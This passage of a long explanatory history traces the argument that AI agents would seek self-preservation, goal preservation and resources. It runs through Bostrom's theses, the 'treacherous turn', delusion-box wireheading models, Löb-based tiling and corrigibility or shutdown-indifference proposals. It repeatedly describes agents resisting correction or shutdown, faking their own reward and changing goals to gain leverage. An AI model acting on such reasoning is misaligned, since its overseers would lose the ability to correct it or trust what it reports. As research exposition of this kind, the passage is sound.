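The reply does not deny that cooperation is often a shared subgoal. The entry LessWrong Wiki's *Benevolence*, which Fox helped to edit, grants that kindness may arise in an AI for this reason even if nobody specified it. A later mathematical model, in MIRI's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, has agents trade only so long as they gain more by trading than by taking resources by force. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's institute.)

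Waser returned to the question in 2014, arguing that many diverse minds solve problems better than a single immense one, so sociability will always "eventually" be the stronger drive, whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But an AI that wanted diverse colleagues could build them, and they need not be human. Waser conceded that a badly designed AI might be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem, and he no longer relied on foresight to prevent this. He wrote that people are restrained by their moral sense, not their rationality, so an AI needs moral emotions that it cannot edit, including an aversion to being without peers.

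This proposal relies on final goals and built-in limits, which brought Waser close to Fox and Shulman, who also thought that kindness had to be designed. To argue that the emotions should be protected from the AI, he cited Eurisko, the program in which one rule got credit for other rules' discoveries. Waser also quotes Lenat's report of a second fault. Eurisko produced a rule saying that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted, and that rule was one of the first to be deleted. This suggests that a program that can edit itself may not even preserve the part doing the editing.

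Shulman (2010) had suggested another way to make cooperation worthwhile for an AI, in case nobody could build a reliably safe one. Designers could give it demands that are easy to satisfy. If an AI can never get more than 10 units of value from anything, and people offer it those 10 units, fighting can only add risk. This works only if the AI is satisfied by what it gets, which turned out to be harder to arrange than it sounds.

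### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had worried since 2001 that an AI's goals would drift, but he did not accept the conclusion Yudkowsky's institute drew from such worries. On 29 October 2010 he published an essay on what he called the institute's Scary Idea, that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of its Friendliness will probably bring about the end of humanity. He reconstructed the argument in two steps. First, such an AGI will probably have a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman ability. Second, the resulting mind will probably not fit human values well enough to keep people around, because those values are complex and fragile and the vast majority of possible minds do not fit them. Goertzel thought the argument made sense "if you accept the premises", but he did not accept them.

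His best objection is to the second step. Most possible minds may well be indifferent to people, but programmers don't pick one at random. They design an AI for a purpose, train it among humans and discard the versions they dislike. The share of possible minds that are indifferent therefore tells us little about how likely programmers are to build one.

Yudkowsky had noticed a related difficulty while arguing with Roko. He wrote that before anyone can say what most minds would do, they have to choose how to weight all possible minds and how to divide events into types of action. He raised this against Roko's ethics, but it applies equally to any estimate of risk that begins with "most minds". Weighting minds by how likely engineers are to build them could give a very different answer from weighting every possible program equally.

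However, programmers who cannot say precisely what they want may do little better than chance in the respects that matter. Bostrom made a version of this reply in his 2012 paper, without mentioning Goertzel's essay. He argued that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values, because its goal is simple to specify. On that view, builders' choices are biased towards the wrong goals rather than random.

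The subgoal argument also rests on fewer assumptions than the Scary Idea. It holds that a capable agent with an open-ended goal will usually find survival and resources useful, however its mind was chosen. People really would give a machine such goals, including traffic control and profit. So Goertzel's objection weakens the estimate of how likely disaster is, but not the claim that a purposeful AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off. A critic of that claim has to doubt that the AI would be an agent with a goal at all, as Loosemore did when he described minds made of many weak constraints.

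### Could an AI be only a tool?

Holden Karnofsky doubted it for a simpler reason. He thought people would probably build very advanced AI as tools rather than agents, because most software already works as a tool. An agent works out which action would score highest on some measure and then takes it, while a tool shows the answer to its user. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route but does not take control of the car if the driver turns the other way. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in May 2012 in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a LessWrong post explaining why he would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. One of his objections was that the institute overlooked the difference between agents and tools.

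If he was right, the argument for self-preservation does not apply. Google Maps cannot find more routes after someone closes it, but it does not choose its actions based on how many routes it will find, so it would not try to prevent someone from closing it.

Yudkowsky replied the following month that a Google Maps for every human problem would need at least four parts that Karnofsky had not explained: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to find good plans without examining every possible one, and a way to explain a plan to a person. A driver mostly wants to arrive soon and can see whether the route is sensible, but someone who asks for a plan to cure a disease cares about many things they didn't mention and may not be able to follow the answer.

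The subgoals can also reappear in the plans a tool recommends. A tool that ranks plans for eradicating malaria by how many cases they prevent may well put first a plan that gathers a great deal of money and prevents any government from halting the programme. The tool recommends these steps because they raise the score, without wanting them. A user who carries out the plan without noticing them, or who connects the tool's output to a bank account, provides the agency the tool lacks. Karnofsky's distinction is real, but it replaces a question about the machine's motives with one about how well people can interpret its advice.

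Bostrom added another reply in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. Software running a powerful search may need to decide for itself where to look and what computing power to use, and it then starts to behave like an agent while it is still looking for the answer. He also gave an example of a search straying far from what its users intended. Researchers set an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but it produced a radio receiver that picked up the signal from nearby computers.

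### An AI that does not mind the switch

Tyler accepted that AIs would be agents and asked whether one could build an agent that does not resist being switched off. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, proposes that designers set the value of being off so that it always equals the expected value of staying on:

$$U(\text{off}) = EU(\text{on})$$

Such an agent gains nothing by fighting for the switch. Omohundro had accepted Shulman's point about strange physics, and Tyler offered this argument in reply to it. The reply works because, under Tyler's rule, the strange possibility counts equally on both sides and cancels out.

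This approach works only if the AI values being on and being off exactly equally. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, someone whom the others call Tim, evidently Tim Tyler, invited readers to find a utility function that lets humans turn an AI off without making the AI want to turn itself off. If the AI values being off slightly more, it will press the switch itself, and if it values being off slightly less, it will guard against anyone pressing it. Even an AI that values both equally has no reason to keep the switch working, and would remove it to save a little electricity.

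Tyler was more concerned about what "off" means. An AI may have built other machines and hired people, and they might carry on its work after it stops. If its goal is to do nothing after a certain date, it may destroy itself to make sure it does nothing, perhaps with a nuclear bomb. It has reason to leave helpers behind if it cares about the world after that date, and otherwise it will push its waste and other problems past the date, where they no longer count. Tyler suggested the AI should first enter a quiet state in which it scores points by not doing its usual work, which gives it a reason to call off its helpers too. He thought this would make most runaway machines fairly easy to avoid, and that getting people to turn off something so useful would be harder.

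### Bostrom's two theses

By 2012, writers had made stronger and weaker versions of the claim that an AI would protect itself. Den Otter had said that survival serves every goal, Omohundro had expected sufficiently advanced AIs of any design to have the drives he described, and Roko had used the word "universal". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated the claim so that critics could not refute it by pointing to a single unusual agent.

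Bostrom separated two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom, or rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, since the man could still be extremely good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

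Bostrom's thesis addresses the old hope that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it. Even if moral facts exist, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would be moved by them, an AI might plan brilliantly without ever grasping them. The thesis has small exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom said in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not whether they are equally easy to build or how likely any of them is.

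The instrumental convergence thesis then concerns what one can predict about an agent without knowing its goal. Bostrom argues that some subgoals would raise an agent's chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Every part of this is weaker than the earlier claims. The range is wide but not complete, it covers situations as well as goals, and the conclusion is about what many agents are likely to do. The thesis is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's counterexample to den Otter, the raider who does best to die.

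Bostrom listed five such subgoals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement (becoming more intelligent and better informed), technological perfection and resource acquisition. Omohundro had first argued that AIs would turn themselves into maximisers of expected utility, but Bostrom did not rely on this step. He thought that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, and that it may save effort by leaving those beliefs alone. His argument requires only an agent that has goals and is good at choosing means, so it is harder to attack with examples of inconsistent people.

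The phrase "wide range" makes the claim cautious but imprecise. Bostrom did not say what share of goals the thesis covers or how to count them, so Yudkowsky's remark about weighting applies here too.

### When the subgoals give way

Bostrom spent much of the paper on exceptions. He limited his claim about survival to agents that have goals for the future and could act to achieve them if they still existed. Even then, he claimed only that these agents would care about their survival "to some degree" in a fairly wide range of conditions.

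Bostrom also thought that keeping one's goals was in a sense more basic than staying alive. This surprises people because they value their lives for their own sake. But software can copy itself or change bodies, so the survival of any particular running program need not matter much to its goals. Suppose a goal needs only one success, and each copy of an AI independently has a 90% chance of achieving it. If there is only one copy, shutting it down lowers the chance from 90% to zero. If three others will carry on, shutting it down lowers the chance from 99.99% to 99.9%, and a modest drawback to keeping it running could outweigh that. Yudkowsky had written this as a line of code in 1999. Bostrom went further and suggested that for such agents, the continuation of the goal might be a key part of what survival means. A population of them could be a "functional soup", in which memories and skills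 move around and only the goals persist. He took this idea from a 1997 article by Alexander Chislenko in *Extropy Online*, so the formal paper does cite one piece of writing from the Extropians' circle.

Goal preservation has exceptions of its own, and Bostrom named four.

The first is social signalling. An agent that nobody trusts to keep its word may lose good deals, so it can make keeping its word a final goal and let others inspect the change. Suppose a deal is worth 30 to each side, but the agent could get 50 by cheating once the partner has delivered. A partner who sees this will refuse, and the agent gets nothing. If the partner can see that the agent's new goal stops it from cheating, the partner will accept and the agent gets 30. Omohundro's exception for an agent that adopts revenge as a goal to deter a robber works the same way, but Bostrom's version shows that an agent can gain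 by becoming more honest as well as more dangerous.

Social preferences are different because other people care about the agent's goals themselves, not only about what those goals predict about its behavior. If a machine's owners would be upset to learn that it does not value them, it may have reason to please them by starting to value them, or to annoy them by refusing.

An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. This is an exception to the rule that goals stay the same, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind the rule, because becoming compassionate satisfies one of the agent's present goals.

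The last is storage cost, the exception Omohundro had already made for a utility function that takes up too much memory.

Bostrom then asked why people so often let their values drift. He answered that they often don't know exactly what they value, and what changes is their opinion of it. But someone who doesn't care much for children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggested that such a person might already want to be someone who loves a child, or might want the life of a parent and accept the new goal as part of it. Both explanations make the decision consistent with the person's present goals. Bostrom had explained away religious conversion in the same way in 1999, which irritated Yudkowsky, but his argument no longer depended on such explanations. He now claimed only that agents usually have a reason not to change their goals, which allows for cases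 where they do.

Bostrom also argued that more intelligence is not always worth having. An agent with reliable advisers may not need it, and thinking takes time and energy. His example was the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The case for self-improvement is strongest when an agent has an open-ended goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future without opposition. New technology is likewise worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh the resources needed to develop it, and an agent may avoid inventions that would threaten its own stability.

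Bostrom conceded less about resources. He argued that even an AI with a modest goal could keep using them after reaching it. His example was an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and another inspection might raise this to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009 if success is worth 1. If using resources carries no penalty and the AI has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop. Shulman's easily satisfied AI has the same problem. The designers could make the AI subtract a penalty for each inspection. With a penalty of 0.001, it would stop at 99.9%, but the designers would have to specify the penalty correctly.

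Competition weakens the case for expansion. An agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything within reach, and one that suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic problems that Bostrom said nobody fully understood. He added that knowing an agent's subgoals is not enough to predict what it will do, because a superintelligence might pursue them in ways no human would think of.

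The paper ends with Waser's subject, though it does not cite him. Bostrom agreed that people might set things up so that an AI best achieves its goals by promoting human welfare. But if an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it one day expects to calculate more of them by destroying humanity than by cooperating, he wrote, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

### The book and Goertzel's review

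*Superintelligence* reprints much of the paper as a chapter. It keeps the same five subgoals and hardly changes the thesis, except that "many intelligent agents" becomes a broad spectrum of "situated" ones, meaning agents in particular circumstances. But Bostrom puts this material to a new use. Brundage (2015) explains in a review that the book moves from the paths by which superintelligence might arrive to its dangers, and then to strategies for dealing with them. Bostrom combines the two theses with a third premise, that the first superintelligence might become powerful enough to get its way against everyone else, and argues that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. The sinister turn of 2012 becomes the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects to be strong later.

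In a long review of Bostrom's book, with the same main title, *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) granted that the arguments had some logical foundation. He complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky showed that a terrible outcome was possible and then talked as if they had shown it to be likely. This is accurate about the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom himself describes as a claim about possibility. It is less accurate about convergence, which is a claim about what agents are likely to do, but only once they have goals of the right kind and the ability to act on them. Estimating the probability of disaster also requires knowing what people will build, and Bostrom's paper contains little about that beyond the remark that simple goals are easier to program.

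Goertzel also thought that the two of them mistook the faults of one design for faults of AI in general. They worried about what a reward-maximising machine would do if its reward were foolish. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind organises itself and outgrows its earlier aims as it develops together with its surroundings. A mind like that might not defend its present goals, but it might also stop caring about people, as Goertzel himself had worried when he wrote about the ninety-ninth generation.

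He also complained that every big idea in the book had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's posts and essays, and wrote that Bostrom had supplied the care of a first-rate analytic philosopher. He was largely right about convergent subgoals, although Clemmensen wrote about them before either man. He was wrong about the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent, which Bostrom had defended against Yudkowsky in December 1998.

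## Has goal preservation been proved?

While Bostrom was narrowing the claim in prose, several computer scientists were building mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves. They had to specify details that an e-mail can leave vague, such as which goal the agent uses to judge a change and what it expects the change to do. Several of these models start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but people can work out how it would behave.

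### Agents that fake their own success

AIXI sits outside its world, so the world cannot damage it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau removed this protection in two stages in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In the first, they gave the agent a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to alter observations before they reach it, and asked what four kinds of agent would do with it.

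A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it sets the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work in a world with a box, it will start cheating by the time it is two-thirds sure that a box exists.

A goal-seeking agent scores once, when it observes that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. Suppose honest work takes ten steps and the box can show the agent a convincing success in two. Faking success is then the better choice if the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 256 chance that the box exists. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI with a goal in the outside world would not fake success, but this agent's goal concerns only what it observes.

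A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box show something monotonous. The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one with no lasting use for the box, because it tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can and learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

In the second stage, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. They added a survival agent, which scores 1 while its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, and argued that the reinforcement learner would come to act exactly like it. Because the box supplies full reward, the learner can lose reward only if something changes its code. They argued this for a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the observed reward to 0.

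The other agents have more complicated reasons to stay intact. The prediction-seeker needs real observations to watch for danger, but real observations are hard to predict. The goal-seeker might make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then fake its success. The knowledge-seeker protects its code because a broken program cannot keep learning. Ring and Orseau presented most of this as "statements" supported by "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could.

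The reinforcement learner in this model never gives up its goal, and it guards the code that contains it. But its designers, who wanted it to do some work, would conclude that it had lost the goal. Goal preservation is of little use to designers if the goal they wrote down was a signal rather than the work itself. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared the box to the original wireheading experiment, in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains. He thought the match was precise for agents that seek reward but less exact for the others.

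Hibbard's alternative, a goal about the agent's model of the world, would not help if the agent rewrote that goal into one it could satisfy by deluding itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proved that an agent that rewrites itself only when doing so brings a strict gain will never rewrite its utility function, because the gain is measured by its present function, and by that measure there is none. RatioBot had the same reason to keep its list, but Hibbard's proof covers an agent that learns about an uncertain world.

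### Can an agent trust its successor?

Hibbard's agent can work out what a rewrite would do. A real program building a more intelligent successor could not simulate all of the successor's later reasoning, so it would need another reason to trust the successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested using proof. His 2003 design, the Gödel machine, may rewrite any part of its code, including its utility function, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function.

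Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, which can then do the same, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. In LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust means that the first agent can formally prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes such a proof surprisingly difficult.

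Suppose that agent A acts only when it has proved, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build agent B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system but thinks faster. A cannot list B's future actions, since it wants B partly to think of things that A would not. A therefore has to prove that whatever B does will be safe. A knows that B will act only on a proof in *T*, so the only step left is to infer "this action is safe" from "*T* proves that this action is safe".

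That step looks harmless, because A relies on *T* for all its own decisions. But by Löb's theorem, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* can already prove *X*. In symbols, with □*X* for "*T* proves *X*",

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box X \to X), \text{ then } T \vdash X$$

So A can take the step only for actions it could have proved safe without B. If *T* allowed the step for every statement, it would allow it for "0 = 1" and so would prove that 0 = 1. A cannot approve B, even though it has found nothing wrong with B. A's future self also acts on proofs in *T*, so A has the same difficulty approving its own continued operation.

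A can avoid this problem by using a stronger system than B. If system 100 can prove that everything system 99 proves is true, an agent using system 100 can trust a successor that uses system 99. But that successor can trust only one that uses system 98, and after a hundred generations there is no system left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this descent, but did not think they had solved the underlying puzzle. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) wrote that an agent with too little trust in its own reasoning cannot make obviously good changes, while one with too much may become inconsistent and make obviously bad ones.

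Löb's theorem does not stop programs from reasoning about programs like themselves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a result about a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a limited search, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, Löb's theorem guarantees that each finds the proof if the search limit is high enough.

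The obstacle also depends on the demand for certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives up exact self-verification and accepts approximate trust over a limited period.

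Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. The machine limits its total risk of error and allots part of it to each change. If it allows a 2.5% risk on the first change and half the previous risk on each later one, the chance that it ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%, however long it runs. If a machine could keep to such a limit, that would be a good answer to Goertzel's worry about the ninety-ninth generation. But Wu and colleagues measure improvement by a fixed utility function, so they assume the machine keeps its goal.

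Hibbard's proof is about whether an agent would want to change its goal. The work on tiling therefore concerns a different question, because even an agent that wants to keep its goal may be unable to tell which successors share it.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest mathematical treatment of whether an agent would want to preserve its goals. At every step, the agent in its model acts on the world and also chooses either its next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it selects actions, with no limit on the changes it can make. Real programs are more constrained, but if an agent with that much freedom avoids harmful changes, a more limited one should too.

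They distinguished three kinds of agent. Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *u′* the function it would have after a rewrite. Let π be its present policy and π′ the one it would follow after the rewrite. Leaving out the details of timing, the three agents score a rewrite as follows:

$$\text{hedonistic: } E_{\pi}[u'] \qquad \text{ignorant: } E_{\pi}[u] \qquad \text{realistic: } E_{\pi'}[u]$$

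The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present function but predicts the future as though rewriting itself would not change its behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its present function but accounts for that change.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything. Suppose its present function assigns 1 to a win and 0 to anything else. With its present policy, it wins 60% of the time. After the replacement, it would have no reason to choose good moves and would win 10% of the time.

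| Agent | Score for keeping its function | Score for the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps its function |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves a theorem about each of three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that gives 1 to everything. It may then care only about surviving to enjoy its score, like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. Every policy a realistic agent adopts will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function.

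The last proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal by the original function, and it is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so switching would lower its expected score, and it rejects the new policy. Its next policy is therefore also optimal by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

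This is a stronger safety result than Hibbard's. He had shown that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but that is true even of the ignorant agent, which might just as well choose a policy that ruins it. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, so it doesn't matter which one the agent chooses. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

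The theorem follows largely from the definition of a realistic agent, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent performs well by its original function. The theorem is still useful because it makes explicit what Omohundro's argument and the Gandhi pill both assume, that an agent anticipates what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its present function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, likewise assumes an agent that cares only about its utility function and can predict which actions would alter it.

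The theorem does not rule out the delusion box. A realistic chess agent whose utility is its reward will refuse to rewrite its utility function. But it may still tamper with the chess program to receive the reward without winning, which leaves its goal unchanged.

A realistic agent is also not always what its designers want. If they specified its function wrongly, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its function to change as it learned about human values, it has a reason to stop the learning. If they built it to try unfamiliar actions occasionally, it may remove that habit, because such actions usually score worse by its present function.

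### Changing a goal to get a better deal

Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent's observations do not depend on its self-modifications, so nobody in the model can treat the agent differently after inspecting its utility function. The assumption excludes Bostrom's mind-scan and Shulman's agent that adopts a desire for revenge to deter a robber. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, considered what happens without it.

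They gave three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an AI would want a new utility function: the AI expects the change to be an improvement by its old function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the function. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would not care how other agents treated it, so it would probably keep its original function.

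In one of their examples, two agents have to agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. Suppose ordinary agents split the money evenly with each other and give in to a stubborn one. If *s* is the share of stubborn agents, becoming stubborn pays when

$$80(1-s) > 50(1-s) + 20s$$

which holds as long as *s* is below 60%. So whether an agent should change its goal can depend on how many others have already done so.

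Becoming more honest is not always an advantage either. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 50 on average, whereas one known to be a liar always loses 10.

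They also found that a paperclip maximiser could use future enemies by making itself visibly hate green paperclips. Those enemies would make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

The title of Miller and colleagues' paper claims too much. They accept that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, which is enough for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They reject only a stronger version, in which almost any combination is possible in any given environment. Their examples are better evidence against the idea that an agent will always keep its goal. But the agent in these examples still uses its old goal to decide on the change, so the examples confirm the reasoning behind goal preservation even though they contradict its usual conclusion.

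In the strongest example, an AI changes its goal twice. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. The first would have made 100 paperclips alone, but the alliance will make 150 of each product, so the change is a good deal by its original goal. They then meet a powerful AI that likes thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. War would leave them with 40 of each product, while submission would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. They now value each item at half a point, so war scores 40 and submission 150, and they submit. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes and now wants there to be no paperclips.

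This could not happen to a realistic agent in the model of Everitt and colleagues, because each policy it adopts is still optimal by the first utility function. In the paperclip example, the agent makes its second decision using the second function, and the result need not be optimal by the first. Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximiser should have agreed to the alliance only with a clause that made it refuse any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. They also expect other agents to worry about a hidden mechanism that restores the old goal, which makes changing goals a less useful way to gain trust.

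In a very competitive world, the changes could go much further. If slightly less trustworthy AIs die out, each AI has to devote more of its utility function to influencing others and less to its original goal, unless they all agree on a limit. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function. Hendrycks expected competition to select among AIs with different goals, whereas the AIs that Miller and colleagues describe would change their own goals to survive the competition.

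### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Miller's agents need a good reason to change their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent could drop its goal for no reason and still be means-rational, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

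In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She did not fail on Monday, because nobody had offered her any cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer had the goal.

Suppose that on Monday Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They reply that an agent must normally secure the means it will need later, but not when the means is the goal itself, because the failure can occur only after the goal is gone.

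The critic has the stronger argument. Marian would be irrational to throw away her only brush on the first day, as Southan and colleagues would presumably agree, and losing the goal has the same effect on the wall. Treating the two cases differently requires a reason why her goal should concern the wall only while she has it. Ordinary goals, such as a parent's wish for a child's future happiness, aren't limited to the time during which someone holds them.

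The exchange did clarify that the disagreement is about whether an agent counts failures at a goal it has dropped. One commenter calculated that Ronya should keep her goal, since dropping it leads to one missed cake. Southan replied that the number of failures is zero either way, because she would fail by "the goal" but never by "her goal". A realistic agent would count the missed cake, but on Southan's account Ronya does not, so she is as indifferent as the ignorant agent even though she foresees exactly what will happen.

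Another commenter expressed this by comparing two quantities that an agent might maximise:

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

The first scores every future state *s* by the values the agent has now, and the second by the values the agent will have in that state. An agent that maximises the first will protect its values, while one that maximises the second will want values that are easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does. The commenter thought developers would probably build the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a prediction about which AIs people will build, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to apply to any rational agent, however alien.

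Southan also denied claiming that AIs will drop their goals, and accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. So the timing argument does not affect the theorem about realistic agents. If it succeeds, it shows that being good at choosing means to an end is not enough to make an agent realistic. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires and found that rationality tends to favour keeping one's desires, but does not always do so.

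### What the theorem covers

Goal preservation has therefore been proved for agents that judge every change to themselves by their present utility function and know what the change will do to their later choices. The proof also assumes that neither the agent's observations nor its utility depend on the change itself. Such an agent will never adopt a policy that does worse by its present function in any situation it thinks it might reach. This holds for any utility function that fits the model, including a foolish one. Nobody has proved that advanced AIs will be agents of this kind.

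The second condition is the hardest to meet. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a property of a self-modifying system, such as safety, will survive its next modification. Adding a supervisor does not help if the supervisor is equally complex and can modify itself, because the same problem then applies to the supervisor. The proof rules out a procedure that works for all such systems, but engineers can still prove things about a particular one, just as programmers can prove that a particular program will finish even though no procedure can decide this for every program.

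Even an AI that keeps its goal may do worse at what people wanted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a model in which a system's score on a measurable proxy rises while its true score falls, even though its goals stay the same. The theorem does not rule this out, because the function a realistic agent preserves may be the proxy.

Designers can build an agent that does not meet the condition about utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn any goal of a certain basic type into one that accepts updates. Suppose the operators want to switch the chess agent to draughts. Under its present utility function, the agent expects 0.6 from refusing and 0 from accepting. The transformed goal gives it 0.6 for accepting, the amount it expected from refusing, so it has no reason to resist. Tyler had proposed the same kind of compensation for an AI that people want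 to switch off. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the transformed agent, because the agent's utility depends on whether it accepts a change to its goal.

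## Has self-preservation been proved?

The theorem about realistic agents covers rewriting an agent but not shutting it down. An agent could refuse every change to its goal and still let people turn it off, as the chess program would if a stronger program were ready to take over its match. To find out whether agents would resist shutdown, some researchers tried to design one that wouldn't, and others tried to prove that most goals would give an agent a reason to stay on.

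### An agent that does not mind the button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so it would have no reason to do any of this. Tyler's rule, which sets the value of being off equal to the expected value of staying on, has the same aim.

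Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wrote the idea down as a utility function and looked for ways it could go wrong. They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets them change it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too. As a small test case, they considered an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

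1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
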